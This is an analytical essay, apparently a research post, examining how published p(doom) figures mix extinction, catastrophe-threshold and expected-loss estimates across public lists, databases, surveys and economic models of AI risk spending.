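A narrow definition of p(doom) can mislead readers more than a loose paraphrase, because it affects how they interpret every number that follows, even those quoted correctly. Shendruk defines the term as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which fits Hubinger's estimate but not Amodei's or Bengio's. The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025) defines it as the probability that AI will destroy humanity, then reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy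 puts it close to 100%. The remark it quotes in support is about control: "You can't indefinitely control something way smarter than you."

Sentence order can have the same effect. In its story on the extinction debate, Axios gives Hinton's supposed chance of extinction, then says Musk "has put the risk as high as 20%", and then gives Amodei's 25%. Axios reports Amodei's words accurately, but a hurried reader will see three estimates of extinction. The story also calls "doom" a catch-all, but it mostly lists ways a catastrophe might begin rather than how it might end.

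Even a short definition can show readers that an estimate may cover more than extinction. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Axios explained that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". Neither explanation makes the estimates comparable.

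Writers can also define their own terms. In the first paragraph of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he will use "x-risk", usually short for existential risk, to mean extinction caused by AI. He needs that meaning for a calculation a few lines later. If mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. The same reduction in the chance of an AI takeover would save fewer people if some takeovers left survivors, and about four million if takeovers killed half of humanity on average.

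## Public lists and comparisons between researchers

Public lists show dozens of estimates side by side and leave the wording of each to a footnote or a link. On 5 December 2026, Wikipedia's p(doom) table had 39 rows in alphabetical order, with values from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.999999% for Yampolskiy. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, ranks its entries from highest to lowest. Many readers will assume that every number in these lists is a chance of extinction. In September 2026, for example, Axios described p(doom) as insiders' shorthand for the odds of "AI killing off humanity".

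Thirteen rows in Wikipedia's table have explanatory footnotes, but only five of those footnotes specify the outcome. (The "Notes" column gives each person's job.) Other sources give the outcome for eight more rows. AI Impacts' list states the outcome beside each estimate, including those by Ord and Yudkowsky. MacAskill described his range on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An earlier version of PauseAI's list had a note on what Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, meant by his estimate. In interviews, Amodei, Bengio, Hinton and Musk said which outcome they meant.

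| Row | Figure | Outcome | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "15", a software engineer | <1% | Humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI | Extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | >10% | Humans are extinct within a decade | Extinction |
| Elon Musk | c. 10–20% | AI ends humanity | Extinction |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | >95% | AI kills "literally everyone" | Extinction |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | Humans doom themselves in any way in which AI plays a causal role | Threshold |
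| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Threshold, undefined |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Threshold, undefined |
| Vitalik Buterin | 12% | Probably AI takeover | Threshold |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | Threshold |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%; >50% | "Existential threat" | Threshold |
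| William MacAskill | 1–10% | "Existential risk from AI" | Threshold |
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | Threshold |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | AI takeover, if transformative AI arrives very soon | Not an estimate |

The other 26 rows don't define doom, although the note for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", suggests extinction. None of the 39 rows explicitly gives a graded figure.

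The dates in the table can mislead too. It dates the 5–50% range from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but the interview behind it appeared in May 2011. Ord published his 10% in 2020, but the table dates it to October 2023, when a news story mentioned it. That story's headline is a question about whether there is really a one in six chance of human extinction this century, but one in six was Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from all causes. The table's source for his 10% is therefore an article that had already reworded another of his estimates.

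### PauseAI's ranking

PauseAI's list has 31 entries: 22 people, four groups and five dangers to a single person, such as a gunshot wound to the chest. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which has a 17% chance of killing the player, comes just below Amodei. Ten pulls, which have an 84% chance of killing the player if the cylinder is spun each time, come just below Yudkowsky. These comparisons make sense if p(doom) is the chance that the reader will die, but PauseAI explains in its introduction that the term most often refers to AI taking over, which readers might survive.

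The entries for groups also mix outcomes. The mean for 44 AI safety researchers comes from Bensinger's 2021 survey, which asked whether the future's value would be drastically less than it could have been. The superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament appear much lower down, with a note that experts in the same study put "AI x-risk" at 3%. That 3% was for extinction alone, but the label "AI x-risk" makes it sound like an estimate of drastic loss of value.

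Comparisons also depend on the conditions attached to each estimate. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives 40%, with a note that the remaining 60% consists largely of "we can pause". In Wikipedia's table, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives 50% if somebody creates artificial superintelligence. If a successful pause accounts for 50 of Meindertsma's 60 points, his chance of doom without a pause is 40 out of 50, or 80%, which is higher than Irving's estimate even though his listed figure is lower.

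### Christiano's 50% and Karnofsky's 10–90%

The footnote to Christiano's row is right that his 50% is for humanity having "irreversibly messed up" its future. But it also gives about 20% for "human extinction", when his 20% was for the death of more than half of all humans. The mistake may come from Christiano's own loose use of "extinction" in the same place. A reader looking for his chance of extinction could take 50% from the table or 20% from the footnote. Both are probably too high, and one commenter's guess implies a figure below 14%.

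The note also attributes the whole 20% to building powerful AI, although Christiano wouldn't describe all of those deaths as coming "from AI". The row includes none of his 2026 estimates.

Wikipedia's table presents 10–90% as the p(doom) of Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, but he never offered that range as his own probability. In August 2022 he wrote about how people might align transformative AI if someone developed it very soon, and remarked that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. The range therefore excludes the estimates he found overconfident. His own estimate could have moved from 20% to 70% without changing it. Wikipedia's footnote quotes the remark in full.

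A ranked list has to give each range a single position. PauseAI lists Karnofsky, the AI entrepreneur Emad Mostaque, Jan Leike of Anthropic and Christiano one after another. Wikipedia's table gives their estimates as 10–90%, 50%, 10–90% and 50% respectively, so PauseAI probably ranks ranges by their midpoints. This makes Karnofsky's complaint about overconfidence look like an estimate of a 50% chance of doom. Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not As Much Of A Doomer* (2023) also lists Karnofsky at 50%, "on a somewhat related question", which may or may not be the same midpoint.

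Alexander's list of numbers for "the risk" appears to include an expected loss of value without labelling it as one. The list gives 10–20% for Christiano, alongside a survey median for extremely bad outcomes and more than 90% for Yudkowsky. It came out in March 2023, the month before the Bankless episode, so Christiano's range probably comes from the 2021 interview, where it was an expected loss. If most failures are severe, the missing label hardly matters to a reader interested in the chance of failure, but it matters a great deal to one who takes the list as chances of extinction.

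The same list gives 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Wikipedia's table now gives him 5–50%. The new range comes with the words "Depending on the definition of doom", so some of the increase could be due to a broader definition, though he may well have become more worried too.

### How the outcome changes a comparison

In August 2025, Buterin put his p(doom) at about 12% and his chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 list of probabilities compared these figures with Christiano's. How much the two men differ, and which parts of their views differ, depends on the outcome being compared.

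| Comparison | Buterin | Christiano | Christiano's figure divided by Buterin's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doom, or an irreversibly ruined future | 12% | 46% | 3.8 |
| AI takeover, if Buterin means that by doom | 12% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2050, or most people dying within ten years of powerful AI | At least 9% | 20% | At most 2.2 |
| Doom without those deaths | At most 3% | 26% | At least 8.7 |

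The gap is nearly fourfold for doom and about twofold for deaths. Even the estimates of deaths cover different outcomes and dates. Buterin's is the chance that everyone dies, while Christiano's is the chance that at least a majority does. As the commenter points out, if AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, the deaths would fall within Christiano's ten years but after Buterin's deadline.

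The last row shows where they differ most. Buterin assigns at most three percentage points to a doomed future that doesn't begin with extinction by 2050, while Christiano assigns 26 to a ruined future in which most people survive the first decade. Extinction by 2050 makes up at least 75% of Buterin's p(doom). The commenter put that share below 43% for Christiano, and probably below 30%. The commenter thought Buterin was too confident that doom would mean early extinction, and suspected that on reflection he would raise his p(doom) but keep his extinction estimate about the same.

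The commenter's own numbers can be compared more directly with Buterin's, because the extinction figures have the same deadline. The commenter gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. That p(doom) is five times Buterin's, so a list of p(doom) values would put the two far apart, even though they gave almost the same chance of extinction.

An extinction figure and a threshold figure can sometimes be compared without further information. Suppose Ann gives 30% for extinction and Ben gives 20% for existential catastrophe, over the same period and under the same conditions, and extinction counts as a catastrophe. Ann's estimate for catastrophe must be at least 30% and Ben's estimate for extinction at most 20%, so Ann is more pessimistic about both. If Ann gives 10% instead, the figures don't show who is more pessimistic, because her estimate for catastrophe could be anywhere from 10% to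 100%. For the same reason, Bengio's 20% for a catastrophe is no evidence that he is more worried than Hubinger, who gives "more than 10%" for extinction.

Single numbers also affect how people label one another. *Varieties of doom* objects to the informal convention that a p(doom) above 10% makes someone a "doomer". Its writer used to give 12% in private, with the caveat that "doom" seemed to cover several different concepts. Buterin also gives 12% for doom, which puts him above the threshold, but his probability of extinction by 2050 could be just under 10%.

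### Low ranks and large losses

If Wikipedia's table were sorted from highest to lowest, MacAskill's 1–10% would be near the bottom. On the podcast he called this range "optimistic nowadays". He gave it as his chance of existential risk from AI, but the question was about misaligned AI trying to take over, so it may cover only that. Later in the episode he put the seizure of power by a small group of people "in the same ballpark of importance" as misaligned takeover. He was there to discuss what he calls grand challenges, developments that could significantly change the expected value of the future, and he counts a change of 0.1% as possibly significant enough.

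Most of the loss MacAskill expects comes from futures that go reasonably well but fall far short of the best. The values for Surviving and Flourishing that he calls close to his own views imply an expected loss of 92% against the best feasible future. Someone who gives a 50% chance of doom and thinks every other future would be nearly the best possible expects to lose only a little over 50%. On a list ordered by chance of doom, MacAskill would rank far below that person, even though he expects to lose much more. His 92% includes losses unrelated to AI, and he hasn't said how much of it he attributes to AI.

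A list could also use other numbers from MacAskill. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3%. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his more recent view that the risk of takeover is "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". Like Karnofsky's, this range describes a band of reasonable views, but ranking MacAskill by its midpoint would move him from well below Bengio to just above.

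A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog holds a similar position and shows the calculation behind it. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger estimated the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone by multiplying five probabilities. They are the chances that people build superintelligent agents, that current methods don't align them by default, that better methods fail too, that no near miss persuades people to shut AI down, and that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone:

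$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 2.6\%$$

This is a threshold figure, but the review later calls it a "credence in extinction from misalignment". The review also claims that readers are much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, a comparison that has to be based on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

The blogger gives roughly another 8% to extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI, but thinks most of the value at stake is in suboptimal futures. The reply *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* disputes the review but credits it with getting "the most important part right". One comment compared the 2.6% with the 5% median among AI experts and concluded that the blogger was about twice as confident that things would be okay. But the 5% comes from AI Impacts survey questions about extinction or disempowerment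 caused by AI advances through any route, including those that don't involve misalignment. The closest match is the sum of the blogger's two figures, about 10.6%, which is roughly twice the median.

A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that estimates for one type of risk depend on how people draw the categories. The commenter therefore wanted anyone who gives such an estimate to give an overall figure too.

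### Disagreements about words and about the world

Another commenter on Christiano's 2023 post found that part of an apparent disagreement with him was about words. The commenter put the chance of an irreversibly messed-up future at 80–90% and had believed that Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%. On learning that it was 46%, the commenter told him, "It seems that we're not as far" apart as the commenter had thought. If the commenter had 20% in mind, the gap shrank from about 65 percentage points to 39. The 26-point reduction came from correcting a mistake about Christiano's view, while the remaining 39 points are a disagreement about the future that a change of definition would not remove.

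In the same discussion, a third commenter put the chance of extinction, takeover or disempowerment above 95% if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano replied that he would put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 50% if nobody made any policy effort to avoid one, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He said the meaning of "no intervention" was seriously ambiguous, but still thought the gap between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement.

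The commenter then explained that the 95% was based on only one assumption, that whatever people tried would prove insufficient. This makes the number less surprising, since a bad outcome is close to guaranteed if we assume that efforts to prevent it fail. The two still disagreed on a factual question, as the commenter was confident that aligning a superintelligence would be dramatically harder than building one, while Christiano thought it "quite unclear how hard the problem is".

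Breaking an estimate down can also reveal agreement. Another commenter on the post gave 24% for takeover and 31% for doom, while Christiano gave 22% and 46%. They nearly agreed about takeover, and the commenter attributed the gap between their doom figures to being more sceptical of catastrophes without a takeover. The commenter also left 33% for outcomes that fit none of the categories. A p(doom) table would show 31%, but the chance of something as bad as doom could be as high as 64% if all of those outcomes were that bad.

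### The lists' warnings

Wikipedia's article notes that the predictions describe different outcomes. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult", and it links each percentage to its source. Without such links and notes, few readers could find out what Karnofsky had said or which future Christiano's 50% describes. The mixture of outcomes also matters less to PauseAI's main argument, that companies shouldn't be allowed to gamble with everyone's future. That argument may only require that many informed people see a substantial chance of something terrible.

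The warnings are less useful to someone comparing two people's estimates, because most rows in Wikipedia's list have no note, and Christiano's note presents his 20% chance that most humans die as a chance of extinction. Some people compare the estimates even though they understand the problem. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the keeper of a database of such estimates wrote that most "aren't directly comparable", then compared them anyway and advised readers to take the results with "oodles of salt".

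AI Impacts' list gives the outcome its own column, which makes estimates easier to compare. It includes Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. It also includes his estimate of a 20% chance that humanity fails to survive in charge of its own future if someone creates something more intelligent than humans this century. Wikipedia's table includes only the 10% estimate.

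## Databases, pooled estimates and economic models

A reader who doubts a number in a public list can usually follow a link and find out what the person who gave it meant. This is harder once the number is a cell in a spreadsheet, one of forty answers in an average, or the death rate in an economic model.

### Aird's database

In 2020, Michael Aird of the research group Convergence Analysis began a database of every estimate he could find of existential risks "or similarly extreme outcomes". He gave extinction and a reduction in the expected value of the long-term future as examples of such outcomes, so the database could include all three kinds of figure from the start.

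He wanted people to stop relying on one source. He thought most of his readers had seen the extinction estimates from an informal 2008 survey of risk researchers, whose median was 19% by 2100, and he expected Ord's estimates to take its place. He hoped that a wide range of numbers would pull readers in different directions and roughly cancel out. This works only if the numbers are estimates of the same thing. Ord gives 17% for existential catastrophe from all causes by 2120, while the database has a 1% median from Metaculus for extinction by 2100. Both could be right, so a reader learns nothing by averaging them.

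Many of the entries came from an appendix in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, where Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) gathered 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They define the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, but they examine only the probability. That would be enough if every claim were about extinction, because the severity would be constant. However, some of the claims are about a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and others don't specify a severity. The appendix therefore gives the probabilities (p) in the expected-loss formula but not the losses (l).

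Aird similarly warns on the front sheet of his database, last updated on 1 May 2023, that most estimates within a category "are not of exactly the same thing". They may cover different periods, or one may be of extinction and another of existential catastrophe. He adds that it is often unclear what somebody was estimating, and that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent because many of the estimators had talked to one another.

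The other way to build a collection is to set the question first. *Forecasting thread existential risk* invited people to post "comparable, standardized" predictions of one event, an existential catastrophe in the usual sense. Every answer is therefore a threshold figure for the same question, but nobody can tell how much of that probability is for extinction.

### A 10% loss recorded as a 1% event

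Nuño Sempere and Ozzie Gooen launched Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts, in March 2021. Its code repository once held a data file built from Aird's database. Each entry has a title, Aird's notes, and a probability each for "Yes" and "No".

The database lists Christiano's 2019 estimate under a title that correctly describes it as the amount by which a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. The notes correctly give the amount as about 10%, but the probabilities are entered as 0.01 for "Yes" and 0.99 for "No". The 0.01 is too small by a factor of ten. It also shouldn't be entered as a probability, because the estimate measures a loss of value rather than the chance of an event. A program that used only the probabilities would read the entry as a 1% chance of an undefined event.

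The missing factor of ten is almost certainly a typo. The Yes/No coding probably comes from the site's design. *Introducing Metaforecast* (Sempere and Gooen, 2021) explains that the site couldn't yet show continuous numbers, so an expected loss had to be entered as a probability or left out.

Christiano's entry isn't the only one with a problem. These are six of the twelve entries on the overall risk from AI:

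| Estimate | As stated | "Yes" in the file | What the number measures | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 survey | 5% | 0.05 | Human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | Extinction |
| Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong | 0–10% | 0.05 | All human life ends, or civilisation collapses and never recovers | Threshold |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.1–1% | 0.055 | Existential catastrophe in the next century | Threshold |
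| Buck Shlegeris | 50% | 0.5 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Threshold |
| Paul Christiano | 10% | 0.01 | Reduction in the future's expected value | Graded |
| Jaan Tallinn | 33–50% | 41.5 | Existential catastrophe this century, perhaps only from AI | Threshold |

The file lists Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as giving a 4,150% chance of "Yes" and a −4,050% chance of "No". Whoever made the file seems to have taken the midpoint of 33 and 50, forgotten to divide it by 100, and then subtracted it from one to get the figure for "No". Garfinkel's entry has the opposite mistake to Christiano's, since the midpoint of Garfinkel's range is 0.55% and the file has 5.5%.

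Tallinn's 41.5 is the strangest of these errors but the least dangerous. With it included, the twelve entries average to a 358% chance of disaster, and anyone who got that answer would look for the cause. Correcting only Tallinn's entry gives an average of 15.5%, which looks sensible. Correcting Garfinkel's and Christiano's as well raises the average to 15.8%, a small change because their errors partly offset each other. Tallinn's error doesn't affect the median, but the other two lower it from 7.5% to about 5.3%.

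Even with the decimal points corrected, the 15.8% average still mixes one extinction figure, one expected loss, and ten numbers that are either threshold figures or too vague to classify. Two of the ten appear to come from the same person, in 2014 and 2020.

Averaging other parts of the file would be even worse. "Yes" sometimes means a good outcome, as in Ord's 50% chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and fulfils its potential. "At or above 30%" is recorded as 0.3, and "≤50%" as 0.5. The Metaculus entry for extinction by 2100 uses the mean of 8% rather than the median of 1%, while the entries from the 2008 survey use medians. Aird's notes appear beside each number, so a person reading one entry at a time could work most of this out.

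It isn't clear whether anyone corrected these values or whether visitors to the site ever saw them. Metaforecast's repository has an entry from April 2021 for a "small change to xriskdatabase", but it doesn't describe the change. The estimates aren't among the sources listed in the launch announcement, but each has a two-star rating on the site's quality scale in the file, which suggests that somebody meant to display them. The data folder was gone by October 2022, after a clean-up that March removed "unused" files. No published average seems to have used the faulty numbers.

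### Why one survey ranked fourth

In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Aird compared the averages from Bensinger's 2021 survey with about 15 earlier estimates from the database. The averages ranked roughly fourth highest. Tallinn's and Shlegeris's estimates were higher, Armstrong's was about level or a little higher, and ten of the others were clearly lower.

This puzzled Aird, because the average of 44 people's estimates ought to fall near the middle of the earlier ones, especially as most of those came from people at the same organisations. As possible explanations, he considered different definitions and time limits, random noise, a survey that happened to attract pessimists, and optimists who were unusually willing to publish their numbers. None seemed to him likely to explain a gap of that size and direction.

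He may have dismissed definitions and time limits as an explanation too early. At least eight of the ten lower estimates cover less than Bensinger's questions, which had no deadline and counted any drastic loss of value. Ord, Garfinkel and James Fodor looked only about a century ahead, and Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, looked only to 2070. The 2008 survey asked about extinction, and Pamlin and Armstrong asked about extinction or permanent collapse. Rohin Shah and Christiano each considered just one way for AI to go wrong. All of these restrictions lower an estimate, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Tallinn's estimate also stops at the end of the century and is still higher than that of Bensinger's survey.

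Christiano's number is also a problem because it is an expected loss rather than a probability. Aird noted that it covered only one type of alignment failure but didn't mention this difference. It hardly matters here, because even if the average failure destroyed only half of the future's value, Christiano's chance of failure would be just 20%, the lower of Bensinger's medians.

A commenter in the same thread offered two further explanations. First, people may avoid giving high numbers under their own names for fear of seeming weird. The commenter had felt odd giving 65% even in a survey that was probably anonymous, because they had expected reputable colleagues to say 10%. Second, the commenter thought that questions about falling short of humanity's maximum potential call for especially high estimates, because people are unlikely to set things up perfectly and small differences in the setup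 could have huge effects. This second explanation applies most to respondents who interpreted Bensinger's "drastically" loosely. The simplest test would be to put Bensinger's questions to the people who made the earlier estimates.

### Four answers from one person

Suppose four people answer a survey about AI doom, and their answers are 15%, 20%, 22% and 46%. The usual ways of pooling them give these results:

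| Method | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | 26% |
| Median | 21% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% |

The last method converts each probability p into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

The odds here are about 0.18, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.85. Their product is 0.0106, and the fourth root of that is 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by 1.32 converts these odds to a probability of 24%.

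All four answers are Christiano's. The 15% is the middle of his 2021 range for expected loss, the 20% is his chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, the 22% is his chance of an AI takeover, and the 46% is his chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. Neither 26% nor 24% is an estimate of any of these. Someone who saw only the four numbers would also conclude that experts disagree by a factor of three, when most of the spread comes from asking one person about different things. (Some of it could be a change of mind between 2021 and 2023.)

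When people really disagree, the choice of averaging method can matter enormously. Fodor's 0.05% and Shlegeris's 50% have a mean of 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 2.2%, because it gives much more weight to extreme confidence. People can argue about which answer is better, but no averaging method can reveal that one input is an expected loss and another is a chance of death. The odds method is slightly worse here, since an expected loss doesn't have odds. If somebody expects futures worse than extinction and has an expected loss of 110%, the formula gives odds of −11.

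Nor do more respondents help. If a share w of the respondents interpret the question in way k, and their average answer is μ, the mean of the whole survey is

$$M = \sum_k w_k\,\mu_k$$

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of M, but M still blends answers to different questions. If 100 people shared Christiano's beliefs exactly and each picked one of the four interpretations at random, the mean would still be about 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 points either way. With 10,000 people, the interval would shrink to about 0.2 points either way. Without anyone changing their view of AI, the mean would rise to 35% if 60% of them thought the question was about an irreversibly ruined future, or fall to 21% if 60% thought it was about expected loss, with the rest split evenly in each case.

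The median protects against a few extreme answers, which is why Tallinn's 41.5 did not distort it. It protects much less against a mixture of interpretations. Suppose 49% of the same imaginary population answer about a ruined future and the other 51% are split evenly among the other three interpretations. The median is 22%. If two more people in every hundred switch to the ruined future, the median jumps to 46%. A real median would shift more gradually, because real people's beliefs vary.

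*Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a short set of slides, lists both problems as common mistakes: combining estimates of extinction, existential risk, collapse and global catastrophe, and using only arithmetic means. It proposes sorting the estimates into categories and then extrapolating to get many estimates of each of a few key quantities. Converting between time periods is fairly easy, since a 17% risk over a century is about 0.19% a year if the risk is constant. Converting a chance of takeover into a chance of extinction requires an estimate of the share of takeovers that kill everybody, and each person has a different view of that share, which they usually don't state.

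Published pools that openly average a graded figure with an extinction figure seem to be rare. More often, the two are already mixed in individual answers, as with Bensinger's respondents, or in the question, as with "extinction or permanent human disempowerment". The forum post *Is it so much to ask* appeals for a reliable aggregated forecast of existential risk. One commenter gave a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which matched some existing aggregates "only by chance", and trusted Ord's estimates more than any forecasting platform or expert survey. Another worry in the discussion was that people who care about existential risk are more likely to take part in such forecasts, a bias that pooling can't remove either.

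### A pool with defined inputs

Alex Bates avoided much of this trouble in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted to test its views on AI. Bates found about twenty usable estimates of individual steps towards catastrophe, mostly in Aird's database, along with Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it. But Carlsmith's numbers had a 2070 deadline and covered misuse of AI as well as loss of control, which didn't match the Future Fund's question. So Bates wrote a new survey based on Carlsmith's steps, and 42 people answered it.

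| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| The AI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 37.6% |
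| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 21.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe for humans | 87.2% | 18.7% |

The last two rows are threshold figures, but they use different thresholds. On average, survey respondents gave a 13% chance that permanent disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe, which lowers the total by about three percentage points. No figure in the chain is a probability of extinction or an expected loss.

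Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, not 18.7%. It is the geometric mean of the results of 5,000 simulations. For each simulation, Bates picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single very low answer makes the product tiny, however high the others are, so about half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%.

The simulations show how uncertain the respondents were as a group, but 1.6% is a poor estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. If we are equally likely to live in a world with a 0.1% risk or one with a 40% risk, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 20%, while the geometric mean is 2%. Bates accepts that it is debatable whether 1.6% would make fair betting odds, and wanted readers to pay more attention to the distribution.

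Survey respondents also had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, and only some assumed that no other catastrophe would come first. Since the simulations combine steps from different people, a single simulated forecast can mix different meanings of alignment. About a third of respondents also typed "50%" where the form required "50", but a validation question caught every case. A similar check would have caught Tallinn's 41.5 in the Metaforecast file, but not Christiano's 0.01, which is a valid probability.

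To show that 1.6% isn't low, Bates compares it to a bone marrow donation with a 1.6% chance of killing the donor. The comparison conveys the size of the number well, but it replaces a chance of disempowerment with a chance of death, and the survey had no question about how many people would die.

### Models that need a death rate

Economists make the same substitution when they put a monetary value on safety. A standard method is to multiply the chance of death by the value that governments place on a life, which requires a chance of death rather than a p(doom).

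The Stanford economist Charles Jones has written two papers of this kind. In 2024 he asked how large a risk society should accept in exchange for economic growth of 10% a year. He modeled the risk as a single chance of AI "killing everyone", and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Because the model's risk is extinction, a reader has to choose carefully which personal estimate to compare with its answer. If the acceptable risk came out at 15%, Christiano's 22% for takeover would be too high, but his 11% for a takeover that kills most people would not. The 11% would still leave out whatever the survivors lose.

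Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and asks how much to invest in making it safer. He models the risk the same way as deaths from Covid-19. The model allows only two outcomes for a representative person, death or the rest of a normal life. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual US output per head.

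Jones chose the 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the next one or two decades. As background he cites the AI Impacts survey, reporting its median estimates of "existential risk" as 5% or 10%. Those medians also cover disempowerment and mostly have no deadline, so they aren't death rates for the next twenty years. Jones doesn't use them in his main calculation, and even if four fifths of the 5% were for futures in which nobody dies, the remainder would still match his 1%. He also runs a version in which the risk can be anything up to 10%. The survey would be weaker support for that range.

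What the 1% stands for makes a large difference to the result. If q is the chance of catastrophe, v the value of a life, d the average fraction of people killed, and s the survivors' loss as a fraction of the value of their lives, avoiding the catastrophe is worth

$$W = q\,v\,\big(d + (1-d)\,s\big)$$

to each person. Jones's case has d equal to 1. If half of the catastrophes kill everyone and the others kill no one, d is 0.5, and W falls to $50,000 if we ignore the survivors' losses. If the survivors lose half of what makes their lives worth living, it is $75,000.

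Halving the risk nearly halves recommended spending. Jones finds that the US should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk at the baseline of 1%, and 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. He gets the same 8.3% if he keeps the risk at 1% and values a life at $5 million, because the model depends only on the product of the two. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed no one but took away half the value of everyone's remaining life would also justify 8.3%. The model could therefore handle survivable outcomes if given an expected loss of personal welfare instead of a death rate. Christiano's graded figures couldn't be used for this, because they measure the value of the future and not the welfare of people alive today.

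A tenfold mistake would matter even more, because Jones calculates that a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending if the other baseline values stayed the same. The same would be true of a 1% chance of takeover if only one takeover in ten killed people and the rest did them no harm.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner used the informal label in the title of their 2025 manuscript, *The Economics of p(doom)*. Jones describes it as a framework for weighing the benefits of AI against the risk of "existential catastrophe". Such a catastrophe needn't involve any deaths, so a reader who wanted to take a death rate from it would have to check which outcomes the number covers.

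All of Jones's figures so far leave out future generations because he wants to show that even purely selfish people should spend a lot. When he counts one future generation as large as the present one, and values each of those lives at $20 million because newborns have longer to live, his recommended spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. Avoiding a 1% chance that everyone dies is then worth $300,000 per person alive today. If half of the catastrophes instead kill nobody and leave the present generation no worse off, but still take away everything the next generation would have had, the value falls to $250,000. That is a drop of one sixth, compared with one half when only the present generation counts. Giving more weight to the future therefore makes the result depend less on whether a takeover kills people and more on how much of the future's value it destroys.

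## Proposals for stating the risk differently

The simplest proposal is to stop using the term "p(doom)". In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King advises people talking to someone who understands probability to say exactly which future events they mean. With everyone else, he would avoid numbers and say things like "It's risky" or "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." He points out that people persuaded the world to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously while mostly keeping probability estimates in academic settings.

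Stating which event each estimate referred to would have prevented most of the mistakes in the news reports and public lists. Plain language wouldn't necessarily help, because someone who hears that we are gambling with our lives will assume that the danger is death, even if the speaker mostly expects a takeover that people survive. Replacing "doom" with "existential risk" doesn't help either, since many people take "existential risk" to mean extinction. One commenter on King's post thought it was usually better to talk directly about human extinction, AI takeover or whatever else might go wrong. Christiano has written that he generally doesn't know what people mean by p(doom).

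Barnard's proposal was to "taboo" the term, which on LessWrong means banning a word so that speakers have to say what they mean by it. A commenter on his post suggested splitting doom into at least four outcomes, according to whether humans survive and whether the future achieves much of value. The person in the worked example at the start would fill in the grid like this, if a takeover that keeps a fifth of the value counts as achieving little:

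| | Much of value achieved | Little or nothing achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans extinct | 0% | 5% |
| Humans remain | 80% | 15% |

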